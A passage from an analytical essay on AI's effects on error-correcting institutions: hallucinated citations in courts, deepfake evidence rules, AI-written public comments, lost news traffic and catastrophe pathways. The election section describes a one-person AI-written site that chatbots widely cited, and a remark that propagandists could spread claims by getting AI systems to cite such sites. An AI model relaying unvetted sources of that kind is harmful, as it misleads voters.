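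There is less evidence that checking itself has got worse. The delays at arXiv show that moderators are overloaded, but they don't show that more errors go undetected. The fake entries in Google Scholar make checking harder, though mainly for one kind of mistake. Bianchi and colleagues' figures could reflect either more errors in the manuscripts or less attentive referees. Tools that detect AI-written reviews don't measure whether ICLR's referees find fewer mistakes than they did in 2019.

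A baseline from before AI could help distinguish between these explanations. Zhao and colleagues' data begin in 2020, so researchers could compare how many ordinary faulty references journals fixed between preprint and publication then and now. Editors could also repeat Godlee's experiment with a similar paper. If today's referees still find two of the eight weaknesses, they check papers about as well as referees did in 1998, and journals mainly need to cope with the volume of papers. If they find only one, automatic reference checks won't be enough, because most of the weaknesses in such a paper are in its methods and reasoning.

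## Whether courts and public agencies can still test evidence

Courts depend on lawyers to find mistakes in the other side's evidence, and lawyers have a stronger motive to look than a journal's referees do, because finding one may win the case. Suppose a tenant sues her landlord and offers a recording in which he seems to threaten her. She first has to *authenticate* it, which means giving the judge some reason to think it is what she says it is, such as her own testimony that she recorded the call. The landlord's lawyer can then cross-examine her, asking which phone she used and where the original file is. Each side can hire an expert to examine the file. If a judge decides the case, the judge usually gives written reasons, and the loser can ask a higher court to look for mistakes in them.

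None of this would apply to the same recording on social media. The landlord, who knows what he said, may never see the post, and if he does, nobody has to listen to him.

Testing evidence still requires people who can recognise a fake. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a paper in which three legal scholars point out that American evidence law assumes judges, jurors and lawyers can tell real media from synthetic media, or at least notice when they can't.

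### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments with earlier judgments, and chatbots sometimes make these up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database Charlotin runs from the business school HEC Paris, describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). A passenger's lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned them, they filed what looked like copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

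Charlotin had found 206 cases with AI-invented material by July 2025, according to NPR (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026. But the quarterly number fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models for the decline, and he doesn't consider invented cases a major problem. The known cases are few compared with the roughly 300,000 civil lawsuits filed in American federal courts each year.

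Nobody knows how many invented cases escape notice. Charlotin's database normally lists a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it omits fake citations that a lawyer quietly withdraws or a judge ignores. If the database contains 90% of all cases involving invented material, about 260 are missing; if it contains 10%, about 21,000 are. In 2025 Charlotin told NPR he suspected there were "many, many, many more".

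The decline in 2026 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Chatbots may be inventing fewer cases, or judges may have grown tired of writing about them. Better models seem the more likely explanation, since looking up a citation has become easier. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for looking up citations. Running one on a random sample of filings would give a much better estimate of the true number of invented cases.

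Opposing lawyers often find fake cases cited in court filings, and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. In one Texas brief, the only real case was the one the other side had supplied. But the opponent is no help if both sides make the same mistake. Legal Cheek's *US judge stops case after lawyers on both sides cite AI-hallucinated cases* (2026) describes a Mississippi dispute over unpaid legal fees in which the judge discovered that lawyers on both sides had cited invented cases. She cancelled the trial and sanctioned both.

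### Invented cases in rulings

Some invented cases go unnoticed and end up in a judge's ruling. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge relied on nonexistent cases in an order refusing to reopen a divorce. A lawyer had apparently drafted the order, a common practice in state courts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) said its author had not seen an appeals court identify such a ruling before. In June 2026, Georgia's appeals judges found another invented case in an order drafted by the plaintiffs' lawyer, according to EDRM's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026). In both cases the practice weakened the court's check on citations, because the judge signed text written by one side.

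A federal case in Mississippi shows that correction can be slow even when the other side spots the errors at once. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes a July 2025 order by Judge Henry Wingate that temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case and attributed to the law four phrases it does not contain. Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft that was issued by mistake.

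The state's lawyers pointed out errors within two days. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, which still cited a nonexistent case, and removed the original from public view. The appeals judges could read the original only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. On 22 October 2026, 15 months after the first order, the judges threw out Wingate's later injunction and moved the case to another judge.

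We know about these rulings because somebody appealed. A losing party who can't afford an appeal may never learn that the judge relied on a fake case. But a fake case doesn't always make the result wrong. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who cite fakes still win because they are right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

### Fabricated recordings

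Fake recordings are rarer in court than fake citations, or at least judges know of fewer. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs filed a video that seemed to show a witness giving evidence. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a flat voice, a blurred face and repeated expressions. She concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025. She relied on flaws that newer video generators are less likely to leave.

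*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case that came to light in 2026. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings, which led to a federal indictment, and nobody seems to have caught the fabrication before then. A grand jury, which decides on federal indictments, hears only the prosecution's side, so the accused, who had the strongest motive to expose the fake, had no chance to do so at that stage. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and a court sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Nobody has shown that AI made the recordings.

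Only 15 of 931 American judges surveyed (1.6%) had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That count would not include any convincing fake that nobody disputed.

Lawyers also call real recordings fake, hoping to benefit from the liar's dividend. In a 2021 New York case, *Lee v. City of Troy*, the defence told jurors without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and won. The judge then overturned the verdict. Unlike a politician on television, a lawyer needs some evidence to make such a claim, and a judge can penalise a lawyer who has none.

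### Two American rule proposals

A committee of judges and lawyers has spent three years considering whether federal evidence rules need to change. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the committee's chair, sets out two drafts.

Draft Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a face-recognition match. If an expert relies on the match, an existing rule requires enough data and a reliable method, properly applied. But a police officer who only ran the search could present the match without meeting that standard. Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to the AI's output. Whoever offers the output would have to notify the other side and ordinarily provide an expert who can explain the system. In exceptional cases, other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests, could take the expert's place.

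The other draft, Rule 901(c), concerns suspected deepfakes. At present, a recording meets the authenticity requirement if a reasonable jury could find it genuine, so the tenant's testimony about her call would normally be enough. Under the draft, the landlord could demand an inquiry only if he had evidence from which a reasonable person could find that AI had fabricated the recording. Phone records showing that no call took place might meet that standard. The tenant would then have to convince the judge that the recording was more likely than not genuine. Her testimony alone usually wouldn't be enough, because a witness can sincerely believe that a fake recording is real.

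This division of the work seems sensible, because if a bare accusation could trigger an inquiry, rich litigants would challenge every recording. But the draft offers little protection against a convincing fake when the victim has no evidence that it is fake.

Neither rule is close to taking effect. An earlier version of Rule 707 was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Critics called it too broad, and in May 2026 the committee revised it but held it back for more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that any version was more than three years away. The committee is keeping Rule 901(c) in reserve because courts have seen few deepfakes. It scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking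 Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Canada has relied on guidance instead. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Kyla Lee, 2026) explains that the council's advice to judges is not binding and creates no new law. The council advises judges to assess a claim of fakery by looking at the rest of the evidence, rather than accept it just because deepfakes exist or dismiss it out of hand. An Ontario judge had already done this in *R. v. Medow* (2025), accepting that deepfake technology is improving but rejecting an unsupported claim that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Judges can apply such guidance immediately, and the council can revise it as the technology changes, but two judges may demand different amounts of proof for the same recording.

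### Public comments

Before American agencies adopt a rule, they generally have to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them. Opponents rarely check those comments the way a lawyer would check the other side's evidence in court.

AI makes the number and polish of public comments a poorer guide to how much people care. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that this happens even if an agency verifies every writer's identity. Suppose that 1,000 people care strongly about a rule and 100,000 care a little. If a good letter takes two hours to write, perhaps half of the first group and one in 1,000 of the second will write one. The agency gets 600 letters, 83% from people who care strongly. If a chatbot cuts the work to a minute, perhaps 90% of the first group and 10% of the second will write. The agency then gets 10,900 letters, 8% from people who care strongly.

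The agency has also heard from 10,000 people who used to be silent, and their views matter too. But it would be wrong to read their letters as signs of strong feeling.

People can flood public agencies without a language model. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake, including 7.7 million submitted by one college student. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that after the 2020 election, activists sent Maricopa County, Arizona, so many records requests that staff had to put aside work on running elections.

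AI makes such campaigns harder to recognise because it can word every letter differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. In a later experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, who answered the AI-written ones almost as often as the ones written by students.

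The Los Angeles Times reported that a 2025 campaign sent Southern California's air-quality agency more than 20,000 comments against limits on gas appliances through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency. The board rejected the limits, though nobody can show that the comments decided the vote.

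American law gives agencies some protection because they don't have to count comments as votes. Officials have to answer the significant points, so if 20,000 letters make the same 12 points, 12 good answers are enough. Software can help group the letters. Courts also review the agency's own evidence. In 2026 a federal judge found that the US health department had based a teenage pregnancy policy on nonexistent citations, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

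### Who pays for the checking

Courts have several ways to discourage fakes. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 for failing to check an AI-drafted brief and then not being forthcoming about it (Fifth Circuit 2026). A New York judge ordered another lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Some courts also require filers to certify that every case they cite exists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions one such rule. It also cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

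These measures work best on lawyers, who can lose their reputations and licences. But in Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which includes suspected cases, 64% of the 100 entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers. Even a senior English prosecutor has cited an invented case to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

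NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a case in which a New York appeals court acknowledged that generative AI can save people money and improve their access to justice, but that opponents and judges may then spend "countless hours" separating fact from fiction. A large company can pass the extra legal fees on to its customers, but a tenant who pays a lawyer by the hour can't. Hiring a forensic expert to defend her genuine recording could cost more than her claim is worth.

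Identity checks on public comments have a similar drawback. They would stop someone from writing in another person's name but wouldn't prevent a flood of sincere letters, and each extra form or fee discourages people with little time or money. Agencies could instead ask a panel of randomly chosen residents for their views, since no group could fill the panel with volunteers.

The cheapest improvement would be for courts to check automatically that every cited case exists when a document arrives. A filer without a lawyer would then learn that a citation was fake before the other side had spent hours on it. The software would not detect that a filer had misdescribed a real case, so an opponent would still have to read the cases.

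Many lawsuits go undefended. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that, where data existed, American courts had decided more than 70% of debt-collection lawsuits by default, typically because the person sued never responded. Nobody tests the lender's evidence in these cases. If a chatbot helped more of these people respond, courts would receive more bad citations, but they would also hear objections to false claims that now go unchallenged.

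## Whether journalism can pay for itself when AI gives the answers

Reporters find some of the errors that courts, agencies and journals miss. Their work prompted both the Canadian paediatric journal's corrections and the retraction of the bixonimania paper. Part of the money for this work comes from readers who find articles through search engines. An answer engine can give those readers a newspaper's findings without sending them to the newspaper.

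### From a search to a reporter's salary

Suppose a regional newspaper finds out that a hospital is hiding its infection rate. The reporters' time and a lawyer's advice cost $10,000, however many people read the story. Over the following months, people search for the subject 500,000 times, and 10% of those searches lead to a click on the story. Each of the 50,000 visits earns 2 cents from advertising. One visitor in 500 also buys a $120 subscription, which adds an average of 24 cents per visit. The story therefore earns 50,000 × $0.26 = $13,000, a profit of $3,000.

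Now suppose the search engine puts an AI-written summary of the findings above the links. The newspaper's costs stay the same, but fewer people click.

| Searches that lead to a click | Visits | Income | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | $13,000 | $3,000 profit |
| 7.7% | 38,500 | $10,010 | Breaks even |
| 6.2% | 31,000 | $8,060 | $1,940 loss |
| 5% | 25,000 | $6,500 | $3,500 loss |

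A fall of less than a quarter in the click rate wipes out the investigation's profit, and if the rate halves, the investigation loses money. People who read only the summary still learn about the infections, perhaps faster than before. The harm comes later, when the editor turns down the next investigation, leaving no findings to summarise.

### What summaries do to clicks

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of the visits where one appeared. But summaries appear mostly for long searches and questions, which may lead to fewer clicks anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb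 and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same data and found that the gap remained after controlling for the wording of the search and for differences between people. The paper still makes no causal claim, because the summaries were not assigned at random.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, randomly assigned whether people saw Google's AI summaries, called "AI Overviews". They had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks, which left Google unchanged for one group and hid the summaries for another. On searches that triggered a summary, people made an average of 0.61 clicks per search on ordinary results when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, so the summary cut clicks by 38%. Hiding the summaries made people no less satisfied with their searches. Google has argued that people who click through from pages with summaries are more valuable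 visitors, but in a later article Agarwal and Sen report that these visitors stayed no longer on the sites they reached.

Publishers' own figures show large losses in search traffic. The analytics company Chartbeat found that Google searches sent 40% fewer visits to hundreds of publishers in July 2026 than a year earlier, a decline twice as steep as the previous year's (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). Ziff Davis, a large American digital publisher, reported a fall of about 37% in visits from Google searches (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

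Google disputes this. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, quotes Google's head of search, Liz Reid, as saying that the overall volume of clicks is "relatively stable". Some older Chartbeat data support Google. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* reports that search had kept its share of total traffic at 565 American and British news sites. But that share included visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, and search can keep its share while total traffic falls. Google and the publishers could also both be right, because Google counts clicks to the whole web, and gains for shops or forums can offset losses for newspapers.

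On the day of the American midterm elections in November 2026, Google showed live results and links to news stories instead of AI summaries, giving a hint of how news traffic changes without them. Goodwin (2026), in *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day*, reports that clicks rose eightfold and the click-through rate rose from 2.6% to 6.3%. The higher rate accounts for a 2.4-fold increase in clicks, so the rest of the rise must have come from news links appearing in more searches. People also wanted news more than usual that day, so the missing summaries may explain only part of the higher rate.

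### Losses that began before AI

By Pew's estimates, American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to about $10 billion in 2022, before Google launched its AI summaries. Much of the classified advertising went to websites such as Craigslist. The economists Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin found that as Craigslist spread from city to city, the newspapers that had relied most on classified advertising cut more staff and covered politics less. Social media then sent readers to news sites for some years, but the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) reports that over three years this traffic fell by 43% from Facebook and 46% from X.

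The timing of the more recent losses suggests that AI has added to the older decline. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that until Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, publishers were mainly losing visitors who came directly to their sites, while search traffic held fairly steady. After that, both kinds of traffic fell. However, Google also changed its ranking system that August, which could have reduced visits to some publishers' sites.

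A rough calculation suggests that the summaries explain only part of the decline Chartbeat measured. They appeared on 42% of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. If every search would otherwise lead to the same number of clicks, a 38% cut on those searches lowers total clicks by 16%. Chartbeat's figure fell by 40% in one year, and summaries were already common when that year began. They probably explain even less of the decline for serious news, because the Reuters Institute notes that Google has largely kept summaries off such searches. Publishers of weather, television guides and horoscopes are more exposed.

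Some people have also taken their questions to chatbots. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study of 2,041 Americans who began using one regularly in its first year. Their use of search engines didn't change for about five months, and then fell by 21.7%. Few people get news from chatbots so far. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) puts the share at 10% worldwide, and Press Gazette reports 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain. That leaves part of the lost search traffic unexplained, including a 41% fall in click-through rates in a year on searches with no summary, which the UCLA Anderson Review also cites.

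AI has therefore reduced visits to news sites, but it has caused only a small share of the newspaper industry's losses so far. Even that small share is dangerous, because a newspaper that has already lost most of its advertising has little left to cut except reporting.

### What happens when a newspaper closes

Investigative reporting is a *public good*: people benefit from it whether or not they pay, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. If the hospital story prevents infections that would have cost $400,000 to treat, the newspaper still earns only $13,000. Newspapers therefore had too little reason to investigate even before AI. Şimşek, in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, expects answer engines to make the shortage of such reporting worse, especially at small and independent publishers. Answer engines would get worse too, since they depend on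 reporting for training and for looking up current facts.

Several studies have measured the effects of newspaper closures by comparing places that lost a newspaper with similar places that didn't. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that after a closure, American local governments paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more to borrow, or about $650,000 per bond issue. Lenders apparently demand more interest when nobody is watching how officials spend the money. Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter found that violations of the law at companies' local plants and offices rose by 1.1% after a newspaper closed, and penalties rose by 15%.

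Losing a newspaper may also harm local politics. After the *Cincinnati Post* closed at the end of 2007, fewer people ran for office in the Kentucky suburbs it had covered most, and incumbents became more likely to win. Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido warn that their study of the closure covers few towns and that their estimates are imprecise.

These effects are modest in percentage terms, and all three studies concern closures that predate answer engines. But the studies show that errors and abuses last longer, or cost more, when no reporter is looking for them. They also leave out any wrongdoing that neither lenders nor regulators discovered.

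Local outlets are likely to close first. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that over two years search traffic fell by 60% at small publishers, 47% at medium ones and 22% at large ones. In the study of people who took up chatbots, the 500 biggest websites lost no significant traffic, while the millions of sites that make up the smallest quarter of traffic lost 41.8%. Most of those small sites are not newspapers, but local newspapers are like them in that few readers know their names and go straight to them. When a local newspaper closes, often no other outlet covers the same town hall.

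### How accurately chatbots relay the news

Chatbots do not always pass on the news faithfully, so readers can lose out even before the reporting stops. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rate about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of answers, with faults such as missing or misleading citations, and accuracy was in 20%. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current pope after his death. The raters worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, and AI companies have since replaced the models tested.

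Newer audits still find many errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy had improved, but that correct answers often left out what a voter needed. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its responses. The audits used different questions and standards, so together they don't show a trend.

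Newspapers make many mistakes too. In a study reported in 2005, the journalism researcher Scott Maier asked 4,800 people named in American newspaper stories whether the stories were accurate. They found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. In a later study of 1,220 articles with factual errors, he found that newspapers had left 98% uncorrected. Newspapers may therefore be much better at exposing other people's errors than at correcting their own. Still, people can read and dispute what a newspaper prints about them, which they can't do with the answers a chatbot gives privately to someone else.

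### A one-person election guide

On 30 October 2026, four days before the midterms, Ian Duncan and Kevin Schaul of the *Washington Post* reported that chatbots were relying on an obscure website called the Ballot Brief for answers about the election. One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, ran the site and used AI to write it. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the newspaper's test results. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but in a second round of tests it also often linked to the Ballot Brief.

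The site contained many mistakes. It credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated this to the *Post*. It also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and gave several members of Congress the wrong committee posts. These are small errors, and nobody has shown that they changed a vote. Werdmuller also worries that the site leans right, because Torres Ezrick had been head of marketing at Rumble, a video service popular with the American right. Chua (2026), in *Where Truth Lies*, sees no malicious intent. On her account, the chatbots drew on the site because its citations and layout made it easy for them to use, although these features didn't make it reliable.

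ChatGPT's citations of the site dropped sharply soon after the *Post* raised the matter, and Copilot's fell after the article appeared, but Claude's increased. The episode also shows how answer engines depend on newspapers to find their errors. The chatbots' users had little reason to suspect anything, and two reporters had to run the tests, compare the site with public records and question the companies. A local newspaper could not easily do that for a county election.

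Someone with worse motives could copy the method. Chua quotes a researcher's remark that "the attack surface has moved upstream", meaning that a propagandist can now spread a claim by getting an AI system to cite a website, without first winning an audience. She proposes that AI systems check sources as a fact-checker would, by looking at a site's age, staff, corrections policy and reputation, and record the result. These checks would probably have flagged a new one-person site, but they might also penalise a new local newspaper with two employees.

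### Outlets that can manage without search

The optimistic case is that AI makes reporting cheaper and loyal readers cover the remaining cost. In the hospital example, costs would have to fall by 35%, to $6,500, for the story to break even at half the original click rate. AI can transcribe interviews and search thousands of documents, but a reporter still has to win a nurse's trust, and a lawyer still has to read the draft. So far the savings look small. In the Reuters Institute's survey of 280 news executives, 67% had not cut any jobs because of AI, 16% had slightly reduced their staff and 9% had added roles or costs.

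Subscription income offers better protection against lost clicks. If existing subscribers' fees contribute $5,000 to the investigation, it earns $11,500 even at the lower click rate and makes a profit. Many publishers are moving in this direction. According to Axios, average page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, as visits from email, apps and direct readers partly made up for lost search traffic. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 53% of executives were confident about their own businesses, though only 38% were confident about journalism. They also planned more original investigations and less general news, which could even increase the supply of the reporting that matters most for correcting errors.

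This works best for well-known national and specialist publications. It may also widen the gap between people who pay for news and people who rely on free answers. Many publishers protect their work by blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. By late 2023, 48% of major news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's, according to Abu-Fadel. As more good sources block crawlers, answer engines have to rely more on sites like the Ballot Brief.

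### Who would pay, and for what

Licensing deals let an AI company use a publisher's work for a fee. Abu-Fadel reports that, according to Google, about 400 publishers have joined its licensing pilot, including CNN and the *Financial Times*. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only 20% of executives expected licensing deals to bring in serious money. Another 20%, mostly from local publishers, public broadcasters and small countries, expected nothing. Gorchinskaya, in *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”*, writes that even leading publishers in many markets have no deal. She quotes Nick Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, who thinks AI companies will stop paying for training material and pay only for current news. That would favour news agencies over a newspaper that spends three months investigating one hospital.

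The deals don't guarantee accurate answers either. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT's search failed completely 57% of the time, even though the test included articles from publishers that had deals with OpenAI.

Publishers have also gone to court. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles without permission. But copyright protects an article's wording, not the facts in it, so a summary that reports the infection rate in new words may be legal even if it takes most of the article's readers. Competition law has helped less than publishers hoped. On 30 September 2026 the American judge Amit Mehta dismissed antitrust claims against Google by Penske Media, which publishes *Variety* and *Rolling Stone*, and the homework-help company Chegg. *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske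 antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes him as saying the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate". He also acknowledged harm to publishers, according to *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026).

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has gone further. In June 2026 it gave Google up to nine months to put clear links to publishers in its AI answers and to let publishers keep their work out of them. Opting out gives publishers some bargaining power, but Agarwal and Sen point out that it doesn't bring readers back. If one newspaper opts out, Google can still summarise a rival's account of the same story, so people still have less reason to click.

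Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, lets sites block AI crawlers or charge them. But sites may need to charge a high price per crawl, because an AI company may need to collect a page only a few times to answer thousands of questions. If crawlers fetched the hospital story 1,000 times, the newspaper would have to charge $3.50 each time to cover its $3,500 loss. If it charged for each of the 500,000 summaries instead, it would need only 0.7 cents per summary. Payment per answer is therefore more realistic, though publishers would need a way to audit the number of answers, and a small newspaper has little power to demand either the payment or the audit.

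Public money could reach the outlets that these deals leave out. Şimşek lists subsidies and levies among the options. Such funding suits a public good because it pays for the reporting whether people read the article or a summary. But officials could use it to punish critical coverage. The Reuters Institute cites a warning from Reporters Without Borders that money troubles have already made news organisations in many places more dependent on governments and their supporters. A council that votes on a newspaper's grant every year could cut it after an embarrassing story about the local hospital. A tax credit for each reporter a newspaper employs would be harder to use that way, because the amount would not depend on what the reporters wrote.

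## Which kind of damage could grow into a catastrophe

When a local newspaper closes, the town pays slightly more to borrow and nearby companies break the law slightly more often. A country can absorb many such losses. A catastrophe is either the death of hundreds of thousands of people or more, or the lasting loss of a society's ability to notice what is going wrong and correct it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a higher bar. It considers only human extinction, a collapse of civilisation beyond recovery, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over the future, even if they stay alive and prosperous. A famine that kills 20 million people is a catastrophe by the first standard but not by this one.

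Damage to knowledge can cause a catastrophe directly or make another danger worse. A forged report that led a president to launch missiles would be a direct cause. Distrust that keeps people from taking a vaccine does indirect harm by raising the number of deaths from a virus. Yang and colleagues have this indirect harm in mind when they warn that our ability to handle all kinds of risk, including those unrelated to AI, may depend on how resilient our institutions are.

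### Five tests

| Test | Widespread false belief | Institutional decay | Fabricated trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Up to millions of believers | Everyone who relies on the institution, whatever they believe | A few decision-makers or one crowd |
| Duration | Months to decades | Years to decades | Minutes to days |
| Reversibility | Fairly high while corrections still reach people | Lower once skilled staff and public support are gone | High for the belief, sometimes zero for the act |
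| Link to irreversible decisions | Indirect, through votes, riots or refused vaccines | Indirect, through leaders who act on unchecked claims | Direct |
| Evidence so far | Changed opinions in AI trials, and older cases of deadly propaganda | More errors getting through, and older cases of mass death | Market falls and riots, but no catastrophe |

Widespread false belief can reach the most people, but it causes deaths only if people act on it. Propaganda has led to deadly action before. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages with good and bad radio reception and estimated that one station's hate broadcasts caused about 10% of participation in the 1994 genocide, though other researchers dispute the size of the effect. For AI, the step from opinion to action has the least evidence, because the persuasion trials measured only opinions, petitions and small donations. Researchers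 could test this step by randomly assigning people to different chatbots for a year and comparing their vaccination records. If the records didn't differ, the case for a catastrophe through mass persuasion would be much weaker.

Institutional decay is most worrying for how long it lasts and how hard it is to reverse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which a society can't rebuild lost human expertise by normal means, because the cost would compete with spending on AI systems that already do the work. In *Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era*, Nguyen (2026) models an economy in which AI-generated content contaminates shared knowledge and institutions gradually lose the ability to tell new knowledge from recycled material. In the main simulation, that loss becomes irreversible about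 nine years before the damage to research productivity does. The length of the gap depends on the model's assumptions, but the order matters because a government that waited for productivity to suffer would act too late to restore that ability.

The claim that institutions can't recover is the weak point here. West Germany rebuilt its courts, universities and newspapers after the Nazi period, and Soviet scientists resumed work in genetics after Trofim Lysenko, who had rejected the field with Stalin's backing, lost power in the 1960s. But both countries could draw on people and knowledge from abroad. If AI weakened the same professions everywhere at once, there might be no outside help. An organisation that replaced its experts with AI and then tried to hire and train new ones would provide useful evidence. If it recovered within a few years, decay would look much less dangerous.

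A fabricated trigger could lead most directly to an irreversible act, but it has to fool people who can check it. It may also arise without anyone intending to deceive. Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI agent that finds a fictional story about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news, which other AI systems then repeat. If investors sold, the story could partly come true. For nuclear war, the least plausible step is getting a fake past satellites and radar, or making leaders misread a real alarm. This path would be much more credible if there were a documented case of a fake raising a country's nuclear alert level, and less credible if commanders reliably rejected good fakes in drills.

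### Seger's rising threshold

Seger (2023) is concerned that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising. She does not assume that false beliefs are spreading or that institutions are decaying. She denies that the present state of epistemic security is especially dire, and she doesn't rely on the threats to it getting much worse.

A society needs enough epistemic security to prepare for and respond to its crises. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk* divides epistemic security into three features: people can get good information, their information environment is reasonably free of falsehoods and manipulation, and they can tell good information from bad. Harder crises require more of all three. In a slow local flood, it may be enough for a few officials to issue accurate warnings and for residents to heed them. In a fast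 epidemic, laboratories in many countries have to share results, governments have to agree on what the results mean, and most people have to follow the advice within weeks.

As crises get harder, a society can fall below the level needed to handle them without getting any worse. Suppose a society improves from 60 to 65 on some scale while the level it needs rises from 50 to 70. It used to be 10 points above the required level and is now 5 points below it. A study that tracked only the society's score would show an improvement.

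In her 2022 article for International Security Journal, Seger writes that in one respect the world is more epistemically secure than ever, because science and modern communications make good information easier to produce and spread. For example, we have vaccines and may be able to deflect an asteroid with a rocket. Yet during Covid-19, conflicting claims and distrust of experts fragmented the public response. She adds that disinformation can hide a growing danger, for instance if loud warnings about nuclear war distract leaders from it.

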